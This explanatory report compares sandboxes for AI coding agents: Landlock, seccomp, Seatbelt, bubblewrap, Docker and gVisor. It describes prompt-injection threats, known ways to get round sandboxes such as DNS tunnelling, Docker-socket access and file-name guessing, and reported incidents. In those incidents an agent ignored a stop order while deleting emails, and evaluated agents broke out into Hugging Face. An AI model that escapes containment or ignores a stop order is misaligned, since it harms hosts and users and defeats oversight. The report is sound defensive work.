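# Container, remote-workspace and kernel-capability sandboxes for AI agents: threats and operating costs compared

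## What are the three kinds of sandbox, and what are they meant to prevent?

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can run without reaching everything else on the computer. Web browsers use sandboxes to contain the pages they load, and cloud companies use them to run their customers' code. More recently, developers have begun to put AI agents in them. An agent here is a program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model chooses and runs commands, edits files and calls tools. When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, it reads the source code, changes a few lines, installs a missing package and runs the test again, often with nobody checking each command first. The three kinds of sandbox that teams use for agents are containers, remote workspaces and kernel-capability sandboxes.

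### From a model's output to a running process

A language model only produces text. Suppose that text includes a request to run `npm install`, which fetches the packages a JavaScript project needs. The agent program has the operating system start the command as a process, meaning a running program with its own memory. The process takes on the identity of the developer who launched the agent. Operating systems grant access mainly by user identity, so the process can normally read whatever the developer can read, including the SSH keys that log the developer in to other machines. It can also open network connections and start further processes, which inherit the same identity. Installing a package often starts such processes, because many packages include their own scripts.

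A process must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to use the disk or the network. Each request, such as opening a file or connecting to an address, is a system call. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, and shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) puts the code behind them at tens of millions of lines. The host is the machine whose files, credentials and kernel the sandbox is meant to protect, and the sandbox's attack surface is the part of the host's code that a program inside the sandbox can reach. A bug anywhere in that code may let the program take over the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), who compared five sandbox products in *AI Code Sandboxes*, distinguished reachable code from exploitable code, because a request can reach a vulnerable part of the kernel and the attack can still fail, depending on the kernel's version and any other restrictions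 in place.

Since the kernel handles every request, it is also a good place to put limits. Many agent programs inspect each command before launching it, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that once the command has started a process, the agent program can no longer see or control what that process does. Approving `python`, for example, in effect approves anything a Python script can do. Limits in the operating system apply to the command's process and every process that descends from it, which is why Anthropic built Claude Code's command sandbox on them.

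### Why an agent needs confining at all

Agents make mistakes, and other people can also steer them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Almost anything a coding agent reads can carry such instructions. NVIDIA's examples include a malicious repository, a pull request, a project's change history and the instruction files that many projects now keep for agents. A developer can be exposed just by asking an agent to look at somebody else's code.

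One answer is to make the developer approve every action, but NVIDIA's security testers warn that users get into the habit of approving without reading, and approval then offers no protection. Another is to have a second model review the actions, or to train the first one to resist injected instructions. Both help, though Anthropic concedes that any such probabilistic defence will miss some cases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. A sandbox is one way to do this. It limits the damage an agent can do if it tries something harmful.

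The harm can take eight forms, which overlap somewhat:

1. Accidental damage is the loss of files or settings through a mistake. A developer reported on Reddit that an agent clearing out a test folder had followed links into his working files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes.
2. Theft of secrets or data means that something private leaves the sandbox, as when planted instructions lead an agent to read a developer's SSH keys and send them to a stranger's server.
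3. Persistence on the host means that an attacker's code outlives the session: the agent adds a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file that the shell executes whenever the developer opens a terminal, and the line later runs outside the sandbox.
4. An attack on the host kernel uses a bug in the kernel's own code, so that a program which had permission only to run tests ends up in control of the whole machine.
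5. Crossing between tenants can happen where several customers or users share hardware: one customer's agent breaks out of its sandbox and reads another customer's source code.
6. Misuse of granted access is harm done through a permission that the agent properly holds. In February 2026 an agent with access to the Gmail account of Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, began deleting and archiving hundreds of her emails although she told it to stop.
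7. Attacks on outside systems use the sandbox as a base. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was evaluating had broken out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
8. Exhaustion of resources takes no break-in, only a runaway script that starts thousands of processes until the machine stops responding.

Both deletion stories come from TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The one about the 48,218 files relies on the developer's own account in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the exact count may be unreliable. The agent made an ordinary mistake, and no attacker was involved. The folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point elsewhere on the disk, and the agent treated them as folders.

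Sources differ on whether a sandbox should be designed for an agent that makes honest mistakes of this sort or for an attacker. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for Apple computers, treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that it has full control of everything inside the sandbox. The design is the same whether the agent turned hostile through injection or through confused reasoning. For a developer's laptop, shayon.dev assumes an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused". The worry there is that the agent reads the wrong file or contacts the wrong server, so the threat model excludes attacks on the kernel. NVIDIA recommends separating the agent's kernel from the host's even for coding tools, because these tools run arbitrary code by design. The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports the stricter view, since by Prasakis's account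 OpenAI's agents got out by finding and exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities, which is more than carelessness. However, it happened during an evaluation at a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about how an ordinary coding session goes wrong.

The meaning of a security claim depends on the adversary a paper assumes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for Linux workstations that assumes the host kernel is trustworthy, and it leaves kernel bugs and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources out of scope. Andronchik and Lokhmakov study the path to the host kernel, but they assume a single operator using their own machines and exclude crossing between tenants. Both papers state these limits openly, but "secure" covers a different part of the list of eight in each.

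### The three families

A container is a group of processes started from an image, which is a packaged set of files with the tools and libraries they need. The processes have their own view of files, network and running programs, so the container looks much like a separate computer from the inside, but it normally shares the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known system for running containers. Coding agents commonly work in a container that the developer's editor starts with the project folder attached, where they can't see the rest of the home directory. Two stronger variants put a second kernel between the agent and the host. One is a hardened runtime such as gVisor, which replaces the standard container engine, and the other is a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

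A kernel-capability sandbox runs the agent's command as an ordinary process on the developer's own machine, with the developer's own tools and without an image or virtual machine. The kernel lets the process read only listed folders, write only to listed folders, and use only listed network ports and operations. Landlock and seccomp on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS enforce these limits. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for commands that last a fraction of a second and run dozens of times a minute, where even a short wait before each one becomes noticeable. The permissions meant here are different from "Linux capabilities", which are the pieces into which Linux divides an administrator's power.

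A remote workspace is a development environment on another machine, which a developer or a program creates and controls over a network. A service called the control plane creates, connects to and deletes these environments. The agent works there on a copy of the project, on a separate machine from the developer's laptop, which holds their keys and personal files. A company can rent remote workspaces by the minute or hour, or run its own. For example, NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design that moves agents off employees' devices and gives each user a virtual machine in a managed environment.

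### Two mechanisms and a location

Containers and kernel rules are mechanisms for confining an agent. A remote workspace is a place to run the agent, and it still needs a mechanism to confine the agent. The three families therefore shouldn't be ranked on a single scale, with kernel rules as the lightest and weakest, containers in the middle and remote workspaces as the strongest.

Two of the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested show how much this can matter. E2B and Daytona both offer remote sandboxes for agents. E2B runs each sandbox in a microVM with its own kernel. Daytona, installed on a server in its default form, ran them as plain containers, and a program that asked for the kernel's version from inside received the host's, character for character. A buyer who knew only that both were remote would have missed the difference that counts most for an attack on the host kernel.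 (Prasakis lists Daytona under both shared-kernel and microVM isolation, so the answer may depend on the version and the configuration.)

Each mechanism can appear in either place:

| What confines the agent | On the developer's machine | On another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel rules | Claude Code's built-in command sandbox | The same command sandbox, set up inside a rented container or virtual machine |
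| Container sharing the host's kernel | A Docker container on a Linux laptop | Daytona, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed it |
| Second kernel | SideKernel, Docker Sandboxes | E2B, Claude Code's cloud sessions |

The mechanisms also nest. Anthropic says Claude Code users can run its command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, which adds limits on individual commands to the outer isolation. In an unprivileged container, however, they must switch to a weaker form of the command sandbox. In its second phase, NVIDIA's managed workspace adds another sandbox inside each user's virtual machine. Docker on a Mac nests automatically. It runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine because they need a Linux kernel, which macOS doesn't have, so a container escape there reaches that virtual machine but not macOS directly.

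A single company may well use several of these at once. Willison reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that Anthropic runs gVisor behind its Claude.ai website, Seatbelt or Bubblewrap (a comparable Linux tool) for Claude Code on a developer's machine, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, another of its agents. The rest of this report therefore treats where a sandbox runs and which mechanism it uses as separate choices wherever the evidence allows.

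### Two boundaries

Prasakis sorts possible harms by which boundary of the sandbox they cross. The south boundary separates the sandbox from its host, and the north boundary separates it from every other machine, on the internet or the local network.

Threats across the south boundary go from the agent to the host. They include persistence, attacks on the host kernel and accidental damage to files outside the project. Threats across the north boundary go in both directions, since data can leak out and attacks can go out, while hostile content can come in. Securing one boundary does not secure the other. shayon.dev gives the example of a sandbox with hardware-enforced isolation and an open network connection, where an attacker who cannot get past the kernel can still send out every secret the agent can read.

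An agent can do harm without crossing either boundary, by misusing access its user granted or by damaging files in the project folder. SideKernel attaches the current folder to the sandbox automatically because developers expect an agent to work on their files, and Prasakis accepts that the agent can therefore read, change or destroy anything in it. When the sandbox is remote, the boundaries move. The host to the south is now a server, perhaps shared with other tenants, and the developer's laptop is one of the other machines to the north. This makes the laptop safer, provided that the connection back gives the agent no way in. Anything the developer copied to the server is protected only by the server's own boundaries.

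### Four measures

This report compares the families on four measures. One is isolation strength, or how hard it is for a program to break out. It is judged by how much of the host's code the program can reach, how often researchers have found holes in the barrier, and how quickly fixes arrive. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine such figures into one score because operators face different threats, and this report follows them for the same reason.

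Threat coverage is the number of the eight listed threats that a sandbox addresses. A sandbox that protects very strongly against kernel attacks may do nothing to stop an agent from deleting an inbox.

Developer friction is the extra work a sandbox creates for developers, such as setting up tools a second time or moving files across the sandbox boundary. It belongs in a security comparison because people can decline to use a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 users of coding agents worked in a sandbox, 7 had tried one and given it up, and 35 had never used one. The respondents came from his professional and university networks, and a third worked in security, so he expects use among developers in general to be lower.

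Running cost and scale covers the delay before a sandbox can run its first command, the memory and computing time it uses, and the staff needed to keep it patched and running. A developer with one agent on a laptop may hardly notice any of this, but a company that starts thousands of short-lived sandboxes repeats the same delay and memory use for each one.

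## How does a kernel-capability sandbox restrict an agent?

In a kernel-capability sandbox, an ordinary program called a launcher gives up most of its own rights and then starts the agent's command, which inherits the launcher's restrictions. No administrator has to install a policy first. On Linux, the main tool for this is Landlock, which has been part of the kernel since version 5.13 in 2021.

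### Building a Landlock sandbox

Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's own documentation, sets out the calls that a launcher makes. For an agent that has to fix a test in `~/project`, they might go like this:

1. The launcher creates a rule set and lists the kinds of action that the kernel should refuse by default, such as writing files or connecting over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. The kernel leaves nearly every kind of action outside this list alone, so a launcher that lists only file actions produces a sandbox with an open network.
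2. It adds rules that make exceptions. One rule could allow reading and running anything under `/usr`, where the compilers are, another could allow reading and writing in `~/project`, and another could allow connections to port 443.
3. It gives up the chance to gain privileges. Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with an administrator's rights no matter who starts them. Once the launcher has set a flag called `no_new_privs`, the kernel withholds those extra rights from anything that the launcher or its descendants run.
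4. It asks the kernel to enforce the rule set on it. After that the process can add restrictions but can't remove any.
5. It starts the agent's command. The command inherits the rules and passes them on to every shell, package installer and test runner that it starts in turn.

Rules can only grant access. The kernel allows an action on a file if any rule for the file or a folder above it allows the action. A launcher therefore can't grant access to the whole home directory and then deny access to `~/.ssh` inside it. It has to grant access to each folder the agent needs, as Salaün recommends.

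A confined program can apply a further rule set to itself, as a test runner might do to restrict the tests it runs. The kernel then allows an action only if every rule set in the stack and the ordinary file permissions allow it. The stack can hold up to 16 rule sets. A child process cannot loosen the restrictions its parent imposed, which is why the kernel can safely offer Landlock to unprivileged programs.

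The rules apply to the files themselves, whatever path the agent uses to reach them. If the project folder contains a link to `~/Documents`, the kernel follows the link and denies access because no rule covers the target. On Linux, this would have stopped a deletion like the one in which a developer lost 48,218 files, but it wouldn't have protected anything in a folder the agent was allowed to change.

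Landlock does not restrict files that the launcher opened before step 4, because the kernel checks most file permissions when a process opens a file, not at each read or write. If the launcher leaves one of these files open, the agent can use it. Until recently, the rules also covered only the thread that applied them and that thread's later children, so a program with several threads running could be only partly confined.

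### What each version added

A launcher can restrict only the actions that the running kernel has rules for. Landlock has gained these rules gradually, and the kernel documentation of October 2026 describes version 12.

| Landlock version | Linux release | What a launcher can newly control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between folders, which version 1 always refused |
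| 3 | 6.2 | Truncation, meaning cutting a file short |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Special commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals to outside processes, and "abstract" Unix sockets, which have no file on disk |
| 7 | 6.15 | Which refusals appear in the system's log |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying the rules to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Unix sockets that appear as files |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports |
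| 11 | 7.3 | Setting `no_new_privs` and enforcing the rules in a single step |
| 12 | Documented in October 2026 | Linux capabilities and namespaces |

Landlock's development has sped up, and versions 8 to 11 all entered the Linux kernel in 2026. Its maintainer, Salaün, submitted them to the kernel's main developers in four pull requests: *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* in February, then those for v7.1-rc1 in April, v7.2-rc1 in June and v7.3-rc1 in August. Developers' machines will often be some way behind these releases. Wang and Zheng tested their sandbox, Sandlock, on Linux 6.18, which provides Landlock version 7.

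Some of the gaps these versions closed were serious. Before version 3, the kernel could not refuse truncation, so an agent without permission to write to a file could still delete its contents. Version 9 matters because programs on the same machine communicate through Unix sockets, and Docker's background service, which usually runs with an administrator's rights, listens on one. An agent that can connect to it may be able to request a container with the host's whole disk attached, and no rule about files or ports would prevent this.

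Landlock can now restrict UDP, the protocol that carries most domain-name lookups, but this support is so recent that much of the literature describes it as missing. Brandt, Morris and colleagues (2026) audited Landlock in *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* and called the lack of UDP control its primary weakness. They blocked UDP by other means because they were worried about DNS tunnelling, in which a program hides stolen data in the names it looks up. A launcher on Linux 7.2 can use Landlock to block UDP or limit it to chosen ports, but allowing port 53 for lookups also allows tunnelling. Landlock's network rules can only specify ports, not servers, so a rule that allows port 443 permits connections to an attacker's server as well as to a package registry.

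A launcher also needs a policy for old kernels. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program checks which version of Landlock is available, drops any restrictions the kernel doesn't support and carries on. In his sample code, the program continues unconfined if Landlock is missing. This is reasonable for an image viewer protecting its user against its own bugs, since a weak sandbox is better than a viewer that won't start. It seems less suitable for an agent, which a developer may leave unattended because they are relying on the sandbox. Sandlock instead refuses to run if the Landlock version is below 6.

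### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Landlock controls access to resources such as files and ports. Seccomp, an older part of Linux, filters system calls. The launcher gives the kernel a small filter program, and the kernel runs it each time the confined process makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, and it can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Chrome, Firefox and the mainstream container systems use seccomp.

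A seccomp filter can't control access to particular files. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address where the path is stored, and a filter can't safely read the path at that address. In Brandt and colleagues' example, the filter can't distinguish a request for `/etc/passwd` from a request for a file in the user's scratch folder.

Landlock controls which files the agent may use, while seccomp blocks access to whole areas of the kernel that the agent doesn't need. Brandt and colleagues suggest blocking `mount`, which attaches file systems, `bpf`, which loads small programs into the kernel, and `io_uring`, a newer interface for disk and network requests. When seccomp blocks a call, the agent never reaches the code behind it, which shrinks the attack surface. Landlock does little to shrink it, because the kernel has to begin handling a request before it can identify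 the file involved.

Brandt and colleagues also tried to break out of a Landlock sandbox. They run science gateways, websites where people submit input to scientific programs, and they worried that malformed input could give a stranger control of the program. From inside the sandbox, they tried to list forbidden folders and opened a shell from the text editor `vi`. They also tried to run a copy of `sudo`, with its administrator flag set, that they had put in a permitted folder before the rules took effect. None of this got them past the rules, but a confined program could still discover the names of files in forbidden folders by guessing names and testing whether each one existed.

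They tried to restore the administrator flag on the system's copy of `sudo` with `chmod`, and they credit Landlock with stopping them, but Salaün's documentation lists `chmod` among the operations that Landlock can't yet restrict. The kernel may have refused because `sudo` belongs to the administrator. If so, a confined agent could still change the permissions on files that belong to the developer, including files outside the project. It could lock the developer's other programs out of those files or expose them to other users of the machine, though it couldn't read their contents that way.

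### Seatbelt and bubblewrap

The counterpart on a Mac is Seatbelt, also called the XNU Sandbox after the macOS kernel. It derives from TrustedBSD, a security framework for an older family of Unix systems. The launcher supplies a profile, a short text that lists which operations to allow or refuse on which paths, and the kernel applies it to the command and its descendant processes. Unlike Landlock rules, a Seatbelt profile can allow a folder but refuse another folder inside it. Agent tools rely on Seatbelt's command-line tool, `sandbox-exec`, even though Apple has marked it as deprecated and may remove it.

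Bubblewrap, a Linux program, falls between a container and a kernel-capability sandbox. It uses namespaces, the kernel feature that gives a container its separate view of the machine, but it builds that view from the host's own folders. It might include `/usr` as read-only and the project folder as writable, and leave out everything else. If the agent then looks for `~/.ssh`, it finds no such folder, rather than being refused access. Bubblewrap is a container in its mechanism, but it has no image, and the agent still runs the developer's tools on the developer's kernel, so in daily use it resembles Landlock more than Docker.

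Namespaces have some drawbacks compared with Landlock. Brandt and colleagues point out that a launcher has to set up namespaces when the program starts, whereas a program using Landlock can first open the connections it needs and then give up the ability to make more. Their scientific codes depend on this. With namespaces, the program may also crash if the launcher leaves out a shared library or the `/proc` folder.

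User namespaces also carry a security risk. An unprivileged process can create one, and the kernel gives the process every Linux capability inside it. Those capabilities apply only within the namespace, but they let the process reach kernel code that normally only an administrator can use. Landlock's version 12 aims to reduce this risk by letting a launcher block both new namespaces and the use of the capabilities that come with them. A launcher that uses both bubblewrap and Landlock's file rules has to apply bubblewrap first, because bubblewrap must rearrange the file system to build its view, and a process under those rules can't do that.

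### Capsicum and the word "capability"

In operating-system research, a capability is a token that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A program without the token can't even request the object. Robert Watson and three co-authors brought the idea to Unix in 2010 with Capsicum, a sandbox for FreeBSD. Wang and Zheng call Capsicum the closest ancestor of their own design.

Capsicum's tokens are file descriptors, the numbers that the kernel gives a program for each file or connection it has opened. A program opens what it needs and then calls `cap_enter()`. After that, the kernel rejects ordinary file paths from the program. The developer doesn't need to list forbidden files, because the program can use only the descriptors it already has or receives from another process.

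Landlock, Seatbelt and bubblewrap fall well short of this. Under Landlock an agent can still name any path on the machine, and the kernel looks up whether a rule permits the request, which is why guessing file names worked for Brandt and colleagues. The rights also belong to whole processes, which leaves room for a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for somebody else. Suppose a build tool may read a private configuration file, and an attacker's script names that file as the input to copy into a public log. The kernel checks only whether the tool may read the file, so it allows the copy. In a capability system, the script would have to supply a token for the file, which it doesn't have.

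The word "capability" in "kernel-capability sandbox" means little more than a short list of permissions. Landlock behaves like a capability system in one small respect, because the right to truncate a file stays with the open descriptor even when one process passes the descriptor to another.

The looser design, based on path rules, works with unmodified programs, which matters because an agent may call almost any program on the machine. A compiler, for example, may open hundreds of files by path in one run, and under Capsicum somebody would have to rewrite it to receive them as descriptors.

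### Sandlock's division of labour

Landlock and seccomp rules have to be ready before a command starts, but an agent decides what to run as it goes along. It may need the network while `npm install` fetches packages but not when the tests run afterwards. Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to have the kernel enforce rules that are known in advance, such as which folders the command can read. A separate supervisor program outside the sandbox makes the decisions that depend on what the command is doing. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

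Sandlock's supervisor uses a seccomp feature called user notification. When the confined command tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the command and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory once, checks the copy, obtains a duplicate of the command's socket and makes the connection itself with the checked address. If the supervisor only approved the address and told the kernel to proceed, the kernel would read the address again from the command's memory, where another thread could have replaced it after the check.

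Starting a program is harder, because the supervisor can't do that on the command's behalf. It has to freeze every thread and process that could alter the memory holding the arguments, read the arguments, and only then let the kernel continue. If it can't freeze them all, it blocks the program from starting.

Developers can attach their own code to these events, for instance to cut off the network as soon as the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a program's name as a boundary, since an attacker who finds `curl` blocked can rename it or write a replacement. They use the name as a signal that a new phase of work has begun, and rely on the tightened rules to confine the agent.

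Sandlock can also make file changes reversible through copy-on-write. The supervisor redirects the command's writes to a separate folder and shows the command the original files with its changes applied. When the command finishes, the developer can merge the changes, discard them or set them aside for inspection. This lets the developer recover if an agent wrecks the project folder it was told to work on, which most kernel-rule sandboxes don't. The feature covers only files, so it can't undo a network request that the agent has already sent.

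Sandlock's design also addresses prompt injection, which is most dangerous when the same process can read private data, receive untrusted content and send messages out. A developer can split a task into stages connected by pipes, each with its own rules. In Wang and Zheng's example, one stage reads a private file and passes the text to a second stage, which converts it to capitals. The second stage has no access to the file's folder, so an attacker who takes it over gets only what comes through the pipe.

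Sandlock doesn't check what goes through the pipe, so a compromised stage can still pass harmful text to the next one. The developer also has to find a sensible way to split the task, which may be difficult when one step needs both private data and the network.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks to see whether the rules worked. In four file checks, the sandbox allowed a read and a write inside the granted folders and refused both outside them. In two network checks, it allowed a connection to a listed server and refused one to an unlisted server. Two more checks showed that one stage could read a private folder while its neighbour could not. In the last two, the sandbox refused to start more than four processes and killed a program that tried to use more than 64 MB of memory.

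All ten tests gave the intended result. They are better evidence that Sandlock applies its policy correctly than that it would withstand an attacker, since nobody in the tests was trying to get around the rules. Sandlock adds only about five milliseconds to a command's startup. In a small compatibility trial, Python, Node, `make` and `pytest` all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

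### nono, Codex CLI and Claude Code

Most developers will use these mechanisms through a ready-made tool. Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent, each include a launcher. The open-source program nono is a separate launcher that can start any agent. On a Mac, all three use Seatbelt. On Linux, nono uses Landlock, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, and Codex CLI first used Landlock and seccomp and later adopted bubblewrap.

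The more important difference is what they confine. With nono, the developer names the folders to share, and the rules apply to the whole agent, including its file-editing tools. Claude Code and Codex CLI confine the commands the model runs, but not the agent program, so a bug in that program or a mistake in its permission checks can affect anything the developer can access. Confining the whole agent avoids this, but the rules must then allow everything the agent program needs, including a connection to the model provider and access to its own settings and login token. The commands it starts may be able to use these as well.

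Claude Code and Codex CLI also have different defaults from Sandlock, which blocks access to the home directory unless the developer grants part of it. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, commands could read most of the disk but write only in the project folder, and their network traffic went through a filter outside the sandbox. Codex CLI's standard mode in 2025 was similar, but it blocked all network access unless the user enabled it. Codex also kept the project's `.git` folder read-only, because Git can run scripts stored there, and an agent could plant one that later ran outside the sandbox.

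Both defaults protect a developer's files from damage better than they protect secrets. A command that can read most of the disk can read an SSH key, and only the network restriction stops it from sending the key elsewhere. Claude Code can also ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and if the developer agrees, the kernel rules no longer apply to that command. Both companies revise such settings often, so anyone relying on a particular default should check it in their installed release.

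### What kernel rules leave exposed

Every sandbox of this kind relies on the host's kernel to enforce its rules, so an attacker who takes control of the kernel can bypass them. Some recent attacks don't require that much control. Brandt and colleagues mention Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, two Linux attacks from 2026 that alter the copy of a file that the kernel keeps in memory. The attacker needs only permission to read the file, which an agent has for most of `/usr`. Landlock can't prevent these attacks, but its restrictions stay on the attacking process afterwards, which may make the attacks harder to exploit.

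The enforcement code can also have bugs. In July 2026 Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4*, submitted a fix for a hole in the TCP rules, which a program could bypass by using TCP Fast Open, which sends data while a connection is still being set up. The changes for Linux 7.2 had already fixed a similar hole in the signal rules. Neither hole gave an attacker control of the machine, but on an unpatched kernel, a program in a sandbox meant to block network access could still have had some access.

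Kernel rules also do little to stop a program from exhausting the machine's resources. Landlock has no rules for memory or the number of processes. In the sandbox as Brandt and colleagues configured it, a confined program could keep starting copies of itself until the machine stopped responding. Containers deal with this through control groups, a kernel feature that tracks what a group of processes uses and enforces a limit when it allocates memory. Sandlock doesn't use control groups. Instead, its supervisor adds up the memory a command requests and kills the command when the total passes the limit. But it counts only requests made through particular system calls, and a program can gain memory in ways the supervisor doesn't track. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy code, but recommend control groups against a program that is trying to use up the machine's memory.

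## How does a container confine an agent, and what does a second kernel add?

A container restricts an agent with several separate kernel features, including control groups, which kernel-capability sandboxes usually lack. Suppose a developer uses Docker to start an agent that will fix a test in `~/project`. The `docker run` command passes the request to the Docker daemon, a background service that normally runs as root, the user with full administrative rights. The daemon then sets up the container and starts the agent in it.

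### From image to running agent

The daemon creates the container from an image, which for a coding agent might contain a small Linux system, Git, Node and the agent program. It contains none of the developer's own files or tools. If the project needs a particular compiler, somebody has to add it to the image.

Next, the daemon creates namespaces, which give the container its own view of the machine. shayon.dev lists the eight kinds that Linux offers:

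| Namespace | What a process inside it sees |
|---|---|
| Mount | The image's files and any shared folders, but not the rest of the host's disk |
| PID | Only the container's own processes, numbered from 1 |
| Network | Its own network interfaces, addresses and ports |
| User | Its own user numbers, so that root inside can be an ordinary user outside |
| UTS | Its own hostname |
| IPC | Its own shared memory and message queues |
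| Cgroup | Its own part of the control-group tree |
| Time | Its own count of how long the system has been running |

Docker supports user namespaces but leaves them off by default, so root in an ordinary container has the same user ID as root on the host. The network namespace doesn't cut the agent off from the network. Docker compares the containers on one host to computers plugged into the same Ethernet switch, which can exchange traffic unless somebody restricts it.

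Control groups can limit the container's memory, processor time, disk traffic and number of processes. A container has none of these limits by default, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*, so a developer who wants protection against a runaway script has to set them with options such as `--memory` and `--pids-limit`.

The daemon also drops most Linux capabilities before it starts the agent, so root in the container can't, for example, load a kernel module.

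Docker's default seccomp profile then blocks about 44 of the kernel's 300 or more system calls. Namespaces don't separate the kernel's clock or its keyring, which stores passwords and encryption keys, so the profile blocks the calls that set the clock or use the keyring. Docker also blocks `io_uring` because attackers could use vulnerabilities in it to break out of containers, and it now blocks one type of socket because of CVE-2026-31431, a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface.

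These protections depend on the software that starts the container. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, applies no seccomp profile unless an operator configures one. An image that runs with a seccomp profile on a developer's laptop may therefore run without one on a company's servers.

Most software works normally under Docker's default seccomp profile, but some profiling tools don't, nor do programs that depend on `io_uring`. The profile also stops a process from creating namespaces, which is probably why Claude Code's bubblewrap sandbox has to run in its weaker mode in an unprivileged container.

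The system calls that the profile allows still reach the shared kernel and any bugs in it, which is why shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls" rather than security boundaries. The program that starts the container can also have bugs. In January 2024, runc, which starts containers for Docker, turned out to leave a file open that gave containers access to the host's files.

### Settings that weaken a container

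An agent in a container needs the project's files, so developers usually mount (attach) the project folder to the container. The agent's edits and deletions then change the files on the host immediately.

Some files in a project also run later on the host, with the developer's rights. These include Git's scripts, known as hooks, and tasks that an editor may run when the developer opens the project. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which covers the company's Docker Sandboxes product for agents, recommends reviewing such files as if they came from an untrusted contributor. It also warns that changes to Git hooks don't show up in `git diff`. Developers should mount only the project folder, never the home directory or the whole disk, and make the folder read-only if the agent just needs to read it.

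Mounting the Docker socket is riskier, because it lets the agent control the daemon and, through it, reach the host's whole disk. Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon, which rules out an agent that might follow a stranger's instructions. Mounting the socket is also confusing, because when the agent names a folder, the daemon looks for it on the host, not in the agent's own container, as a post in the Google Groups discussion *Running gVisor inside a docker container* points out.

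Privileged mode (`--privileged`) is another setting to avoid. It gives the container every Linux capability and access to all the host's devices, and it disables the seccomp profile. According to shayon.dev, developers often use it to get `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, the one capability they need to build another sandbox inside the container. The result is arguably weaker than an ordinary container with no inner sandbox. Granting only `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is better, but it still gives the container broad powers, including mounting file systems and creating namespaces.

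### Rootless containers and development containers

In Docker's rootless mode, the daemon and the containers both run without root privileges on the host, inside a user namespace that belongs to an ordinary user. Docker's *Rootless mode* distinguishes this from the `userns-remap` option, in which the containers lose root privileges on the host but the daemon keeps them. Rootless mode requires an administrator to reserve at least 65,536 extra user IDs, which the kernel assigns to users inside the containers.

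With this arrangement, an attacker who takes over the daemon no longer controls the whole machine. The benefit is smaller on a developer's laptop, because root in the container corresponds to the developer's own account outside it. An agent that broke out could still read the developer's SSH keys. Rootless mode also relies on unprivileged user namespaces, which carry a security risk. Ubuntu has restricted them by default since version 24.04, so some installations need an extra profile for AppArmor, another Linux system for limiting what programs can do.

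Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists the limitations of rootless mode. Containers can't use AppArmor profiles, overlay networks (which connect containers on different hosts) or checkpoints (which save a running container's state). The default network setup is slow, and ports below 1024 need extra configuration. The most serious problem for agents is that, on machines that still use the first version of control groups, Docker ignores limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes, so a developer may believe that a limit applies when it doesn't.

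A development container is an ordinary container that a code editor works in. A configuration file in the project specifies the image, the tools and the folders to mount, so everybody on the project gets the same tools. The editor starts the container from this file and runs its terminals inside it, so an agent launched from one of them also runs inside the container. But an agent can often edit the configuration file along with the rest of the project, so the developer should check it before rebuilding the container.

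The protection a development container offers depends on its settings. VirtusLab, a software company, compared sandbox tools that run on a developer's machine. Only two of the container-based tools, Agent Sandbox and Sandcat, plug directly into an editor as development containers. Most of the container-based tools run the agent as a non-root user, but Leash and Agent of Empires run it as root. TSK removes the most Linux capabilities, Agent Sandbox removes some, and the others keep the defaults.

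### gVisor answers system calls itself

gVisor is an open-source replacement for runc. According to gVisor's *Docker Quick Start*, a developer adds it to Docker's configuration and restarts the daemon. They can then run existing images with it.

When the agent's process makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and passes it to the Sentry, a program that acts as a kernel for the sandbox. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process on the host. It has its own code for files, memory, networking and processes, written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C.

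If the agent's process requests its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in a table and returns it without contacting the host's kernel. Other requests need some help from the host. For example, when one process waits for data from another, the Sentry may need the host's kernel to pause one of the Sentry's threads. The Sentry makes its own system call for this and never passes the agent's call through to the host.

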